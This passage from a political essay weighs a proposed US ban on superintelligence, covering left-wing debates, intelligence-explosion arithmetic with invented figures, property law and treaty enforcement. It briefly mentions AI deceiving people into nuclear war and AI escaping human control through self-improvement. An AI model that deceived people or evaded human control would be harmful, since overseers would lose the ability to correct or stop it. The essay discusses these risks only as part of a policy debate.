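For that evidence, Phillips cites sources outside the AI companies, including Britain's AI Security Institute and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to the banking system. Their warnings are good evidence against Seymour because neither sells AI. However, they concern attacks on banks and computer networks, which fall far short of extinction. Phillips says readers need not find extinction especially plausible to accept that AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics think.

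This makes Phillips's case easier to accept, but the case then supports the bill's regulator better than its permanent ban on superintelligence. If the danger is that AI agents will break into banks, the government could require tests and licences and allow any model that passed. A ban makes sense only if no test could be trusted, or if even one failure would be unacceptable.

A stronger argument for the prohibition draws on Garrison Lovely's 2024 claim that the owners of a system able to threaten humanity would be very reluctant to switch it off. If he is right, a law has to take effect before the system exists, when stopping is easier. Jacobin discussed his case for confronting the industry in its 8 September review of his book *Obsolete*.

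On 24 September the magazine published an article by Branko Marcetic, "AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here." A socialist can agree with that title and still support the ban, because present destruction is not evidence against worse destruction later. The title fits Sanders's March bill, which demands safeguards on electricity prices and jobs, better than it fits his September bill, which deals with what AI might become.

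Wittekindt, a Marxist who does not fear extinction, answers Robinson's question by listing the routes that worried experts describe: a lethal new virus, attacks on infrastructure, or a deception that leads people to start a nuclear war. He adds that experts admit AI would have to become far more sophisticated to do any of these. Coxon himself said on television that today's models pose no risk of extinction. He and Wittekindt disagree about whether AI could improve fast enough to escape human control.

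### Can AI improve itself without limit?

Coxon fears an intelligence explosion, in which a company uses AI to help design a model that is better at AI research, and that model helps design a still better one. Wittekindt calls this "an impossibility" with present technology. He argues that bottlenecks strictly limit how fast AI can advance, and that the idea of an explosion rests on a philosophical misunderstanding of how AI works. In his account, the models' abilities come from the human knowledge they have absorbed.

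An example with invented figures helps to separate the claims. Suppose people working alone need 12 months to produce each new model. In the table, AI starts helping with the second model and speeds up the work further with each later one.

| Model | Months if AI is no help | Months if AI halves all the work each time | Months if AI halves the research but training always takes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
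| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 12 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Third | 12 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Fourth | 12 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Fifth | 12 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Total | 60 | 23.3 | 32.4 |

The third column shows the explosion: if the halving continued forever, an unlimited number of new models would arrive within 24 months. In the fourth column, a remaining computing bottleneck keeps the time per model from falling below three months, which prevents an explosion, as Wittekindt says it would. But the fifth model still arrives in under three years, instead of the five that people alone would have needed, and later models arrive almost four times a year. Regulators who need a year to study each model would already have lost control of the process.

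Research might also get harder as the easy discoveries run out. If each model made researchers twice as fast but the next one needed twice as much research, every model would take 12 months, and AI's help would only keep progress from slowing down. Nobody has established which of these patterns is closest to the truth, so "impossible" is too strong.

Evidence from 2026 counts against Wittekindt's claim about where AI's abilities come from. Transformer explains that training no longer consists only of predicting the next word in human writing. Companies now also reward models for the answers people prefer, and train reasoning models to work through problems step by step. In subjects such as mathematics and programming, a computer can check whether an answer is correct, so a model can learn from attempts that no human wrote. DeepMind had shown the principle in 2017 with AlphaZero, which learned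 chess and Go without data from human games. Wittekindt's view is more plausible where a computer cannot check the answer, as in most of politics and history.

AI research lies somewhere between the two. A program can measure whether a new training method makes fewer mistakes, but each test may need expensive computing time, and someone has to decide what is worth testing. Companies already use AI for some of this work. Dario Amodei promised in November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop the next, so the company was evidently already using its models this way. This is well short of the process without human input that Casar wants to ban, but it is the first step that Coxon describes, and Wittekindt has to show why the later steps cannot follow.

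His political complaint, that a few companies have taken humanity's collective work and now sell it back, would be just as valid even if AI could improve itself. It might be harder to argue, since an owner could say that the latest abilities came from machines and not from anybody's books, but a Marxist would answer that the machines were themselves trained on those books.

If Wittekindt is right about self-improvement, the ban on superintelligence would forbid something nobody can build, so it would not affect the companies. The pause would still affect them, because it applies to any system that takes enough computing power to train.

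### Has the left ignored AI?

Dan Kagan-Kans's article in Transformer accuses the left of refusing to engage with AI. He quotes Joshua Achiam, then head of mission alignment at OpenAI, who thought the left had given up its part in discussing humanity's long-range future and would regret it. Kagan-Kans's examples of the left's complacency include the writer Cory Doctorow's description of AI as a "spicy autocomplete machine".

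Kagan-Kans compares the autocomplete argument to an old conservative argument that carbon dioxide cannot matter much to the climate because it makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere. That argument leaves out how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, just as "It only predicts the next word" leaves out what a machine must be able to do to predict words well. Kagan-Kans is right that a description of how AI works cannot show that it is harmless. But such a description cannot show that AI will become superintelligent either, and climate scientists had measurements of warming to settle their dispute.

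Catherine Bracy mostly agrees with him in *The Critics are Right*. Her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 groups working on AI policy in California, so she is an exception to the charge. She thinks the left has good policies but has not connected them to questions that trouble ordinary people, such as what makes a life meaningful if machines can do everything. In her view, the right talks about children, relationships and the dignity of work, while the left talks about "algorithmic bias". She attended the meeting in New Orleans that produced the Pro-Human declaration and was moved by a mother whose child had died after using a chatbot.

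She also defends the left, arguing that campaigns that reach the public are expensive and that progressive groups have less money than the right or the AI safety organisations, which she says reserve their harshest criticism for people like her. She takes seriously a rebuttal by the technology writer Brian Merchant, who argues, in her summary, that the left currently owns the issue. Later events partly support Merchant, because the most drastic AI bill in Congress comes from Sanders, its best-known democratic socialist. They also support Kagan-Kans, who had already named Sanders as a lonely exception, because Seymour and Robinson mocked the fear behind the bill in the month Sanders introduced it.

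Bracy says it makes no political difference whether AI is about to become superintelligent, because it is already changing society. That is true of most of her coalition's work, since a law against biased hiring software is worth having however capable the software is. But the case for using scarce votes on the Sanders and Casar bill depends on how likely someone is to build the superintelligence it would ban.

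### What a ban would do to property

A ban limits what owners may do with their property. OpenAI would still own its models, rent its chips and keep its profits, but it could not build superintelligence, possibly the most profitable product ever. Sanders's other AI bills would limit property in different ways. One, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would give the government a stake in the large AI companies, which he wants to use to pay Americans $1,000 a year.

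| Sanders's bill | What the companies would lose | Who would own them |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, March 2026 | Permission to build new data centres, for a time | Their present owners |
| Government stake, June 2026 | Half their shares | The government and their present owners |
| Superintelligence ban, September 2026 | Permission to build superintelligence, and for a time other advanced AI | Their present owners, unless they broke the law |

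The ban could cost shareholders the same amount as losing half their shares. For example, investors might value a company at $1,000 billion because they think it has a 20 per cent chance of building superintelligence, which would make it worth $3,000 billion, and would otherwise be worth $500 billion (0.2 × 3,000 + 0.8 × 500 = 1,000). If they believed that a ban would work, they would value the company at $500 billion. Shareholders would also be left with $500 billion if the government took half their shares without payment, but the public would then hold the other $500 billion and the company would still be trying to build superintelligence.

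The two bills also conflict. A government that owned half of the company in the example would lose $250 billion by enforcing the ban, and voters who expected $1,000 a year from its shares might object. The World Socialist Web Site's warning about state shareholding applies here. A socialist who wants both bills would do better to pass the ban first, so that the existing shareholders bear the loss instead of the government.

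American law makes banning a product much easier than buying out its maker. In 1887 the Supreme Court let Kansas ban brewing beer without compensating Peter Mugler, whose brewery lost most of its value. Later courts have required payment in some cases, but a government can normally outlaw a product without buying it. Buying out OpenAI's investors and staff, by contrast, would cost nearly $1 trillion.

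Fear of a technology has also led Congress to go beyond prohibition. In 1946 it gave the federal government ownership of the country's enriched uranium and plutonium, and private companies could not own any until 1964. Few in Washington considered this socialism. Sanders's office compares the bill's prison sentences to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but under the bill the government would take assets only as punishment for breaking the rules, and companies that obeyed would remain entirely in private hands.

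For an anticapitalist who accepts the remedy premise, the bill's weakness is that the AI companies would keep the same owners. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that Sanders himself told the Senate that his critics were asking the public to trust "the multibillionaires who own the major AI companies". Under his bill, the companies would still compete, so each would want to build a system just below the legal limit before the others did. They would have lawyers to argue about what counts as "most domains", and money to spend on candidates who favoured a higher limit. Congress could also repeal the "permanent" ban.

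A reformer can reply that most successful bans have had this defect. Companies that lost money when governments banned asbestos stayed in private hands, and few have brought it back. But asbestos had substitutes, and no government expected to lose a war without it. The comparison helps least with the most important question, whether the state would want to enforce the ban against an industry it regards as a source of power.

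### The anarchist doubt

Anarchists expect that a department of AI would protect the state's own access to the technology. In Krist WM's account, states restrain particular capitalists to keep the whole system stable, and communist governments joined the technological race too. President Trump wants to encourage superintelligence, and even if Congress passed the bill over his veto, he would nominate the official who decided which companies could resume work.

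Countries could secretly break a treaty banning superintelligence, as the Soviet Union broke the 1972 convention against biological weapons. It joined the convention but secretly enlarged its weapons programme, and the anthrax that leaked at Sverdlovsk in 1979 came from a facility that violated the agreement. The convention against chemical weapons has worked better. By 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, under international inspection, although Syria had hidden some of its weapons. Inspectors might find large AI projects easier to detect than a germ laboratory, since 10,000 chips need a building and a lot of electricity. Detection will get harder if engineers learn to build equally capable systems with fewer chips.

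The anarchist alternative is for people to refuse the work themselves. Coxon refused alone, and Anthropic carried on without him. The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI suggests that if most of a company's researchers left together, they could stop it faster than Congress could. But rival laboratories would continue, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause pledge. The refusal would have to spread to every leading developer, including those in China, where independent unions are illegal.
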